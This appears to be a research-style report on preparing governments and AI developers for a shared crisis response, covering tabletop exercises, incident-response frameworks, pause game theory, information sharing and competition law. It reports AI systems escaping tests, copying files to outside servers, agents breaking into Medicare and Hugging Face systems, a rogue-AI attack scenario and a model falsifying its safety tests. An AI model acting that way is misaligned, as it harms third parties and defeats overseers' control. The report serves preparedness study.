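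The term "loss of control" may cause the most trouble in a crisis. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish degrees of loss of control and note that the term now appears in California law and in the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The national security survey suggests that many officials don't equate it with disaster. Although 87 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, only about a quarter saw that much chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2050. If the same people answered both questions, at least 62 per cent gave the first outcome a 10 per cent chance or more and the second a lower one. An official who hears a developer report a "loss of control" could therefore picture something much milder, or much worse, than the developer means.

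The word "incident" does not specify a cause. After the escapes in the summer of 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked what the test instructions had said, because without them outsiders could not tell whether the cause was the model's own behaviour or a badly specified test. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object similarly to the term "AI" in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They show that military "AI" includes systems with very different faults, and recommend naming the particular system. In a crisis call, "the model copied its files to an outside server at 14:10" would be safer than "we have had a loss-of-control incident".

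### Who should act?

The Delphi experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. Both groups received median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for most risks. These ratings do not show which group should act first.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The US Treasury replied that "we can't pause" because China won't (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

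Officials also differ among themselves, and one official can take different positions within weeks. President Trump did so between September and November 2026, though his tone changed more than his policy. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

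That November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe, because leaders also use them to bargain and reassure. But they suggest that Washington could fear a Chinese lead while Beijing worries about losing control of AI, with neither government trusting the other to stop.

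Views on who should act can also depend on a technical forecast. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that 46 per cent of the foreign policy experts they surveyed expect only a few actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54 per cent expect dozens. They suggest that the first group expects progress to keep requiring enormous computing power and the second expects it to become cheap. A crisis group could include every important developer if the first group is right, but would need a way to deal with developers it has never met if the second is.

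### Which disagreements could a crisis team carry?

People can act together without agreeing on everything. Let *p* be the chance of a harm if nobody acts, *L* the size of the loss, and *C* the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. The precaution is worth taking if

*p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose two members of a crisis group put *p* at 15 and 75 per cent. Both should support a precaution if the harm it does, *C*, is 5 per cent of the possible loss, as might be true of cutting one model's internet access for an hour. Only the second should support a precaution if *C* is half the possible loss, as might be true of withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses rely on. A wide spread in estimates of *p* therefore prevents agreement only on the more harmful precautions. Members who agree on *p* can still disagree about *C*, for example if only one believes that any pause would give China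 the lead.

| Disagreement | Could a team carry it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When AGI will arrive | Yes | Few decisions in the first days depend on it |
| How likely a catastrophe is | Yes, for cheap and reversible steps | A low estimate can be enough to justify them |
| Whether the model or its instructions caused the behaviour | Yes, at first | Both explanations support containing the model |
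| What it would cost to pause | Not if a pause is the next step | Members who agree about the danger could still reject it |
| What a developer has to report, and when | No | Others cannot respond to something they do not know about |
| Who may order a restriction | No | Time passes while members argue over authority |

This division follows from the argument above, but no experiment has tested it. It is consistent with evidence that groups use scattered information better when their members know who is expert in what, even if they disagree about the answer.

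Disagreement about the cause becomes harder to work around once the model is contained. People who blame the instructions will want to correct them and restart the model, while people who think the model resisted control will want to keep every copy switched off and will distrust the model's account of what happened. Before any crisis, organisers could ask each participant to write down what evidence they would need to agree to a restart.

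## What have AI crisis exercises built so far?

AI crisis exercises have helped governments find out what they lack, such as agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis and independent ways to examine a model. There is little evidence that the exercises have built a shared understanding among the people who would have to work together. Most published exercises included officials and analysts but not AI developers, and those whose methods are described in most detail did not measure what participants understood before and after.

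### Two hours with a rogue AI

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs a series of tabletop exercises called "Day After AGI". In each exercise, 10 to 16 people discuss a crisis for two hours, with no preparation. They usually play members of the US National Security Council, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis unfolds over two turns. In each, an expert briefs the participants, who ask questions and then recommend what the president should do. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first decisions. RAND kept the format short so that it could repeat each scenario with many groups.

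*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, participants learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading through networks worldwide.

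Participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | What it would mean for relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a move against Taiwan | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China would be a welcome partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly across the world | Rapid cooperation would be essential |

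Participants thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. This limits how long a crisis group can work without agreeing on the cause of an incident. The group can postpone deciding whether a model or its instructions were at fault, since containing the model makes sense either way. But if it wrongly blames a foreign government, its first response could make the right response much harder.

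Participants identified some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. A crisis group could agree on a list of such measures beforehand and act on it while investigators looked for the cause.

The scenario did not include who was responsible, so it is not surprising that participants discussed it. It is more informative that their responses were incompatible. The findings come from notetakers' records, which RAND analysts used to judge which issues had mattered most.

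### Officials without agreed thresholds

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI made existing biological threats somewhat worse or changed them completely, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or to pursue the people who might misuse them. Two officials could therefore agree that the threat was urgent and still have different priorities for responding to it.

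*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of the three sets, with one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government funding, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the government could no longer limit the attacks by pressuring one company.

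The officials had no agreed threshold for when such attacks became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Some of that debate may have been useful, since the student teams in LePine's broken-link experiment were more likely to find a workaround if they diagnosed the problem together. But whether an event counts as a national crisis is partly a matter of definition, which officials can settle in advance.

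The officials also could not reliably assess the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. They suggested that governments could use public funding and contracts as leverage to get more information. In a joint exercise, they could have asked a real developer what it would know in the first hours and how soon it could share that information.

### Playing the other side

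In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, two teams represent states, such as the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. In each turn, every team chooses its policies and research without knowing what the others have chosen, and a facilitator then decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

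The facilitators noticed that players with technical backgrounds often focused on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation or markets. This suggests that people from different professions bring different mental models to the same situation, and an exercise that mixes professions could reveal those differences.

Playing another organisation's role resembles positional rotation, the deepest form of cross-training. The facilitators believe it helps players understand the motives and constraints of others. However, an official who plays an AI executive relies on their own idea of how an executive behaves, and may become more confident in a mistaken idea if no real executive is there to correct it. The facilitators also saw that players, mostly from the United States and Europe, were more comfortable playing Western governments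 and companies than Chinese ones, but it was unclear whether the more confident portrayals were more accurate.

These lessons are weaker evidence than the number of games suggests. They come from three facilitators, who had filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators also helped design the game, decided the outcome of many moves and co-wrote the paper, so some of the patterns they describe may come from their own expectations about AI.

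### Who was in the room?

Of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Eleven of the officials took part in the same run. Smith and colleagues list no AI developers among the participants, who nevertheless concluded that the government might need AI companies' help to analyse a rogue model.

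Developers may well have taken part in other RAND exercises, since RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes hundreds of simulations for a wider audience that includes industry leaders. The format does not exclude them. RAND used it in the 1990s to study attacks on information systems, and its *Strategic Information Warfare* describes exercises that brought senior national security figures together with representatives of the telecommunications and information systems industries.

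AI companies have been running exercises of their own. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, or even power and water. Their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and they hope to shape the laws that would follow. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios without treating them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

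Curi does not mention any officials taking part. If none do, companies and officials are rehearsing separately, each having to imagine the other's part, and each could come away with a detailed but wrong idea of what the other would do.

In June 2024, US federal officials, companies that operate AI models and cybersecurity firms ran their first joint simulation of a cyberattack on an important AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants said such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a second exercise that September and published a playbook for voluntary information sharing in January 2025. These exercises brought together people who might have to work together in a real crisis, but they dealt with attacks on AI systems. An AI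 system that is itself the attacker would raise other questions, such as who has the authority to order a company to switch it off.

| Exercise | Who took part | Were developers and officials there together? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, four runs | 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts | No |
| Viral Uplift, ten runs | 119 officials, analysts and subject experts | Unclear |
| European exercises, three sessions | 15 to 20 senior officials in each | No |
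| Intelligence Rising, 43 games | Mostly students, researchers and staff of think tanks, with four games for AI companies | Not by design |
| US cyberattack simulation, 2024 | Federal officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms | Yes |
| Companies' planning, 2026 | Senior executives | No officials mentioned |

Some people also move between AI companies and government. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, including one from OpenAI and one from Meta, part-time reserve officers. Both moves bring technical knowledge into government. But a former employee's knowledge of a company soon goes out of date, and the reserve officers' job is to advise the Army on technology, not to prepare for an AI crisis. An exchange like the one between American and Russian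 flight controllers would work in both directions. A developer could place a current member of its incident team in a government crisis centre during exercises, while an official joined the developer's response team.

### What the response plans cover

Researchers have also started to write plans for an AI crisis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments help protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and that governments and developers build stronger safety cultures. In October 2025, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND published an outline for responding to a loss of control. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), the outline concentrates on the institutions and governance that a response would need.

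Gruetzemacher finds that work on the subject generally follows five steps, close to those in a standard US government guide to computer security incidents:

1. Detect the incident.
2. Verify that it is real.
3. Contain the AI system.
4. Remove the threat, so that it does not return when containment ends.
5. Recover from the damage.

Gruetzemacher's own framework covers the last three steps and ways to make society more resilient beforehand, but not detection or verification. Gruetzemacher recommends different kinds of containment depending on how control was lost. If it was lost by accident, for example when many AI systems interacted too fast for people to follow, the recommended response is automatic "circuit breakers" like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, the response should escalate in planned stages, in the worst case to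 shutting down power supplies.

The Robot Insurgency exercises suggest that responders may have to choose a response before they know the cause. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work if detection and verification go badly. That seems realistic for a circuit breaker, which needs no diagnosis, but it is much less realistic for shutting down power supplies, which officials would be unlikely to order without strong evidence.

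Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) draws lessons from three earlier crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries acted quickly, partly because they already existed and had a common understanding of how trouble spreads between banks. In 2017 the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because they had not received central advice early enough. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments mostly improvised separate responses.

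Chatham House therefore recommends preparing agreements, networks of technical experts and diplomatic back-channels before an AI crisis. This advice is sensible and fits the research on teams, but the three crises differed in other ways that could explain much of the contrast. For example, central banks could lend money within days, but nobody had a COVID-19 vaccine to distribute in early 2020.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) give the most specific advice on who should lead. They urge governments to name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, and to check which AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators they could rely on for help. They also propose a table that records, for 65 government capabilities across 28 scenarios, whether each capability would be needed and whether a government could improvise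 it. So far they have rated only 13 of the capabilities, each at most twice and without outside experts. All but one of these seemed to need preparation, and the ability to coordinate institutions ranked high under most of the priorities a government might choose. The ranking is tentative, but naming a lead institution takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even if the ranking changes.

Mengesha and colleagues also warn against planning for too narrow a range of events. In the 2000s, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind the US government's list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which skewed the list. AI exercises may be developing a similar bias. The Robot Insurgency runs, the European exercises, the 2024 simulation and the companies' own planning all centre on cyberattacks. This focus could be a problem even though a cyberattack may well be the most likely crisis. The crew of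 the USS Vincennes misread an airliner partly because they had prepared for a particular kind of attack.

None of these plans is built around a standard command structure such as the Incident Command System. The five steps put the work in order, and a lead institution would settle who is in charge overall, but people would still need to know who runs each part of the response and where a company's staff fit in. Governments could combine these plans with such a structure by having the lead institution head a unified command, with the developer's engineers in operations and outside safety researchers in planning.

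### Did the exercises build shared understanding?

To show that an exercise builds a shared mental model, researchers would have to measure participants' understanding before and after it. They would also have to bring the same people back for a different scenario to show that the understanding lasts and is useful.

Smith and colleagues report none of these steps. They ran one scenario with four different groups and recorded what each group discussed. This suited their purpose of finding gaps in the government's preparations, because varied groups were likely to find more. RAND plans to run the scenario again with better-developed options and to look for patterns across scenarios. That should improve the plans, but it will not show whether the participants have become a better team.

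Gruetzemacher and colleagues think Intelligence Rising changes players' minds. They saw players come to accept that AI could transform society, and many became humbler about strategy. In 2024 they said a separate study was testing this more rigorously with surveys and interviews. But players could all become more worried about AI and still disagree about what would cause a crisis.

The exercises may still have had some effect on shared understanding, since briefings have changed teams' mental models within hours in experiments. The effect would be of limited use, though, if the participants never worked together again. Organisers could test for it inexpensively by adding a short questionnaire to exercises already planned. The questionnaire could combine relatedness ratings like Lim and Klein's with predictions of what a colleague from another organisation would do. Ten items would make 45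 pairs, which participants could rate in less than ten minutes. If everyone completed the questionnaire before and after the exercise, the organisers would learn whether participants' views had moved closer together and whether they predicted one another better.

### How could researchers test joint planning?

Researchers would need an experiment, not a questionnaire, to find out whether joint exercises prepare people better than rehearsing separately. They could randomly assign groups of four to one of three conditions, with two officials, an employee of an AI developer and an independent safety researcher in each group.

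| Condition | Three exercises over three months | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Together | With their mixed group of four | With the same group |
| Reshuffled | With their mixed group of four | With people who trained in other mixed groups |
| Separate | The same scenarios, with colleagues from their own organisation | With a mixed group of strangers |

If the groups that stayed together and the reshuffled groups both did better than those that rehearsed separately, joint exercises would have taught people something about one another's roles that they could use in a new group. If only the groups that stayed together did better, the benefit would depend on knowing particular people, and an organisation would lose it whenever staff changed jobs. If all three did equally well, organisations could save effort by rehearsing separately. The reshuffled groups might also do best, as the newly mixed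 drone teams did when Gorman and his colleagues changed the task unexpectedly.

The final test should differ from the earlier exercises in its cause as well as its details. For example, participants could rehearse three attacks by criminals and then face a model that has been falsifying its own safety tests. The organisers would give each member some facts that the others lacked, and cut off one channel of communication halfway through. They could record how many of those facts reached the whole group, how long the group took to find another channel, and whether it changed its account when new evidence contradicted it. Assessors who did not know how a group had trained could score all this without deciding what the perfect response was.

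Researchers would measure participants' mental models before the first exercise and again just before the final test, so that success in the test could not have improved the measured models. A second test a year later would show how much had lasted. Because participants lose nothing by sharing facts in a game, the organisers could give some members a reason to withhold a fact, such as a penalty for their own organisation if it became known.

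The number of groups needed depends on the size of the benefit. Let *d* be the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, researchers need about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

groups in each condition. A large difference of 0.8 would take 25 groups in each, or 300 people in all. A medium difference of 0.5 would take 63 groups in each, or 756 people. Researchers can often manage with fewer by allowing for each group's score in an earlier exercise, but this would probably help little here, because in LePine's experiment performance before the change barely predicted which teams adapted.

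The ten Viral Uplift exercises involved 119 people for two hours each, so recruiting 300 for four sessions would be ambitious. It might be possible if the organisers invited the staff who would draft advice and join the emergency calls, rather than inviting ministers and chief executives. Those staff would also do most of the coordinating in a real crisis.

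## Would shared understanding hold between rival AI developers?

Shared understanding could change what rival AI developers do in a crisis if each would hold back as long as the others did. If a developer could gain by continuing while its rivals stopped, shared understanding would change little, and someone would have to change the developers' incentives. But rivals can agree on signals, contacts and how to report facts without trusting each other, as the American and Soviet navies did in 1972 to avoid accidents that neither wanted.

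### When would a developer pause?

In the experiments on teams of teams, everyone usually worked for the same score, so the main obstacle was not knowing what the others would do. Rival AI developers may also want different things. An invented game separates the problem of predicting what others will do from the problem of having different goals.

Suppose two developers find that their newest models have the same dangerous flaw. Each has to pause or continue without knowing what the other has chosen. The table shows how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice.

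| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Let *q* be the chance that the rival pauses. On average, pausing pays 4*q*. If continuing alone pays 3, continuing pays 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 2 + *q*. Pausing is better when

4*q* > 2 + *q*,

or when *q* is more than two-thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A developer that puts *q* at 0.5 will continue, because that pays 2.5 on average and pausing pays only 2. If joint planning convinces it that *q* is really 0.8, it will pause, for 3.2 instead of 2.8. Planning could also have the opposite effect, if the developer learns that its rival is determined to continue.

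Now suppose continuing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the developer would capture most of the market. Continuing is then worth 2 + 3*q*, which is more than the 4*q* from pausing for every possible value of *q*. In this prisoner's dilemma, both developers continue and get 2 each, even if they understand each other perfectly and would both prefer the 4 they could have had by pausing together.

It is hard to tell whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view that the industry may need to slow down but that no company can risk doing so alone. That view fits both games, since pausing alone yields 0 in each. The difference is that in a prisoner's dilemma a developer would continue even if it were certain that its rivals had paused, whereas in a stag hunt it would pause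 too.

Asking the developers may not settle this. In both games, a developer does better if its rival pauses, whether or not it plans to pause itself, so it always has a reason to promise a pause. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about the stag hunt in 1990. In experiments, people who exchange messages before such a game often coordinate better, but they play for only a few dollars.

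The real choice is also more complicated, because there are more than two developers, they can slow down without stopping, and a company that thinks a catastrophe unlikely will see less value in a joint pause.

### Former rivals on the same side

A crisis might bring competing AI developers together in a single response, with a common interest in its success. *Cutthroat cooperation* (Johnson, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2006) studied teams whose members were first rewarded for competing with each other and then for cooperating. After the switch, they shared less information than other cooperative teams, and they decided faster but less accurately. The reduced sharing explained part of the loss in accuracy. The researchers argue that moving from competition to cooperation is harder than moving the other way.

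In a crisis, AI developers would be moving from competition to cooperation, which is harder than the reverse. Even if a government removed every advantage of continuing alone, their staff might keep guarding information out of habit.

Having team members discuss their roles may be a simple remedy. Beersma, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2009), in a follow-up also titled *Cutthroat cooperation*, studied 75 four-person teams working for cooperative rewards. Teams that had previously competed did worse than teams that had not, but the difference disappeared when members discussed and allocated their own roles. This is one of the better arguments for planning roles jointly before a crisis. However, these discussions took place after the switch to cooperative rewards, so the experiment does not show that they would work among people who are still competing.

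People who are still competing tend to hold back what only they know. In 2009 Toma and Butera gave groups a hidden-profile problem, in which the key facts are scattered among the members. Competing members withheld more of the facts that only they had than cooperating members did, but no more of the facts that everyone had. They were also more reluctant to give up their initial preference. A crisis call between rivals could therefore sound open and informative while leaving out the most important facts.

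Many real situations reward both the group and the individual, and Uhlmann and Barnes explain that people tend to favour themselves when the two conflict. They found that professional basketball players less often helped teammates score in the playoffs than in the regular season, and that teams rewarded individual playoff scoring with better contracts. Tougher opponents could explain some of the change in play. But if higher stakes do make people more selfish, cooperation in routine meetings is a poor guide to cooperation in an emergency.

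Competition may reduce cooperation partly because it creates winners and losers. *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams* (2024) cites an experiment by Buser and Dreber in which people cooperated less after competing for a prize, and about as little when the experimenters awarded the prize at random.

Trying to understand a rival can make people behave worse. In experiments published in 2013, Pierce and colleagues found that considering a competitor's point of view made people more willing to deceive, apparently because they expected the competitor to exploit them. Organisers who have developers play one another's roles in an exercise should therefore choose a scenario in which the companies could all gain by cooperating.

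Most of these experiments used students and small rewards. Companies have reputations to protect and will deal with each other again, which should make them more careful. They also have far more to lose by sharing.

### Anthropic's conditional pauses

Anthropic has put in writing how its restraint depends on its rivals. Its earlier safety policy implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment because, Anthropic argued, if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the game's terms, a company that pauses alone gains nothing for itself or for society.

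The new policy commits Anthropic to delaying its most capable models in two situations:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

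Taken at face value, this is how a developer in a stag hunt would behave. But the condition that covers every competitor is hard to meet. If each of five rivals independently had a 90 per cent chance of adequate safeguards, the chance that all five had them would be 59 per cent. Anthropic also expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

If each developer would stop only with proof that its rivals had stopped, and none could check on the others, they might all continue. Shared understanding could reduce this problem, provided the information developers share is credible.

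A revision in July 2026 kept both commitments. Since April, Anthropic has also written that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This leaves it free to act alone, but rivals cannot tell from that wording when it will.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, so the February version partly made an existing condition more visible. They prefer this honesty to a promise Anthropic would not keep, though some people who had read the promise as binding lost trust in the company. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards. Any rule that burdens a developer for admitting a danger has this weakness.

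### How long a breach took to reach a prime minister

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Australia's Medicare health scheme and retrieved some non-public data. The government says the agent did not obtain personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct how news of the breach spread.

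| Period in 2026 | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI finds and records the breach, after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knows about the breach but has not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, has OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office does not know |

OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses for public tip-offs, and staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and had notified Australia in an unacceptable way.

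These delays had different causes, and joint planning would have shortened only some of them. The last nine days look like a pure coordination failure. OpenAI had offered a briefing and evidence in its email, so a named contact on each side could have saved most of that time. During the first 54 days, a contact would have had nothing to report, because OpenAI had apparently not yet noticed the breach.

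The 29 days in between are harder to interpret. OpenAI may have been checking its findings, may not have known whom to tell, or may have been reluctant to disclose something embarrassing. Planning would help in the first two cases, but the third would call for a legal deadline. At best, better coordination could have removed about 38 of the 92 days.

### The people in between

Shared understanding between organisations depends on the staff who talk to outsiders, and an employer can see those staff as a risk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate how its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3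 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". As Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Wang says she was told the reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting. OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so outsiders cannot judge who is right.

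The dismissals can frighten other staff regardless of who is right. In a joint letter, the three wrote that current employees were now afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. If colleagues believe contact with outsiders is dangerous, they will say less on a crisis call. Each company could reduce this fear by writing down beforehand what its liaison staff may share, with whom, and who can approve an exception at short notice. Clear rules would also protect the company by letting it show that someone had broken them.

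### What rivals already share

Rival developers do exchange some safety information. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, after a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers, they all signed a voluntary agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes three categories of information that it covers:

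- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards)
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. For example, they can use it to improve their safeguards or test their models for danger, but not to build a better product.

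The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has improved their models' security. The Forum has not published figures and has an interest in reporting success, but the exchange is good evidence that competition does not rule out all sharing. Telling a rival about a jailbreak does a company little harm, and a disaster at one company could lead to regulation of them all. Each company therefore gains from sharing as long as the others share too, as in the stag hunt of game theory.

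The three categories do not include when a company intends to release a model or whether it would pause, the facts that would matter most in a prisoner's dilemma. Important developers, including Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and all the Chinese companies, do not belong to the group. The Forum plans to invite other developers and explore sharing with governments.

The Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value if companies fear it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reports, so that telling a rival about a near miss does not create a duty to report it to a regulator. The argument is reasonable, though the separation would also suit the Forum's members. A company could tell only its peers about a serious incident, so a law would have to define clearly which incidents companies must report.

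### Competition law

A joint pause could also be illegal. Under US antitrust law, courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", meaning without considering whether they had good effects. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Lawfare points out that developers who agreed to pause would be promising each other not to build or release new models. If a court saw that as limiting output, it would hold the pause illegal per se.

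Uncertainty about the law also discourages much more modest cooperation. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) criticises this and wants new guidelines with a "safe harbour", a description of safety work that the agencies would not challenge. On 23 February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance.

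The dispute grew sharper that autumn:

- In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).
- The same month, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to make cooperation of this kind legal.
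- AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could protect the leading companies' profits as well as the public. But a company could want both kinds of protection, and an exemption could be narrow. In 2020, for example, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let competing medical suppliers coordinate deliveries during the COVID-19 pandemic with some protection from antitrust claims. Officials took part, and the cooperation had a defined purpose.

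Planners could begin by exchanging the names of contacts, agreeing on what "contained" means and reporting security flaws. These steps carry the least legal risk because they do not limit what anyone sells. Discussing release dates or a joint pause might, so developers would be wise to do that only with government lawyers present.

### Secrets that officials cannot share

Government secrecy creates a similar gap. US officials can normally share classified information only with people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work. Getting a clearance can take months, and foreign citizens, who make up much of the AI workforce, are generally not eligible. An official might therefore urge a developer to take a step as drastic as withdrawing a model, but be unable to mention the intelligence report that prompted the request.

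In hidden-profile experiments, members could share everything they know if they thought to. Here the law forbids sharing everything, so encouraging people to speak up would not be enough. Each developer could have a few cleared staff on call at all hours, and officials could prepare an unclassified version of any warning so that they can tell the company what to do without revealing the source. The two sides could also agree on a phrase that means "I cannot explain, but this is serious". Officials would have to use it rarely, or developers would stop believing it.

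AI developers can share a safeguard while keeping details of the danger secret. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test its models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, partly in a top-secret setting. The two then developed a filter for dangerous conversations, and Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum.

### What two hostile navies agreed

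In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed, blocked and threatened each other. In May 1967, the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Both governments worried that an accident could start a war, and in May 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It set rules for encounters between the two navies without limiting their size or requiring either side to trust the other's intentions. Most of these rules have a possible counterpart among AI developers.

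| The 1972 agreement | A possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Ships use agreed signals to show what they are doing | Common wording for whether a model is contained, withdrawn or still running |
| Each side gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft | Notice before a risky test that could reach other organisations' systems |
| Crews do not simulate attacks on the other side's ships | Developers do not let agents probe one another's systems without permission |
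| Naval attachés exchange information about incidents | Named contacts, available at any hour |
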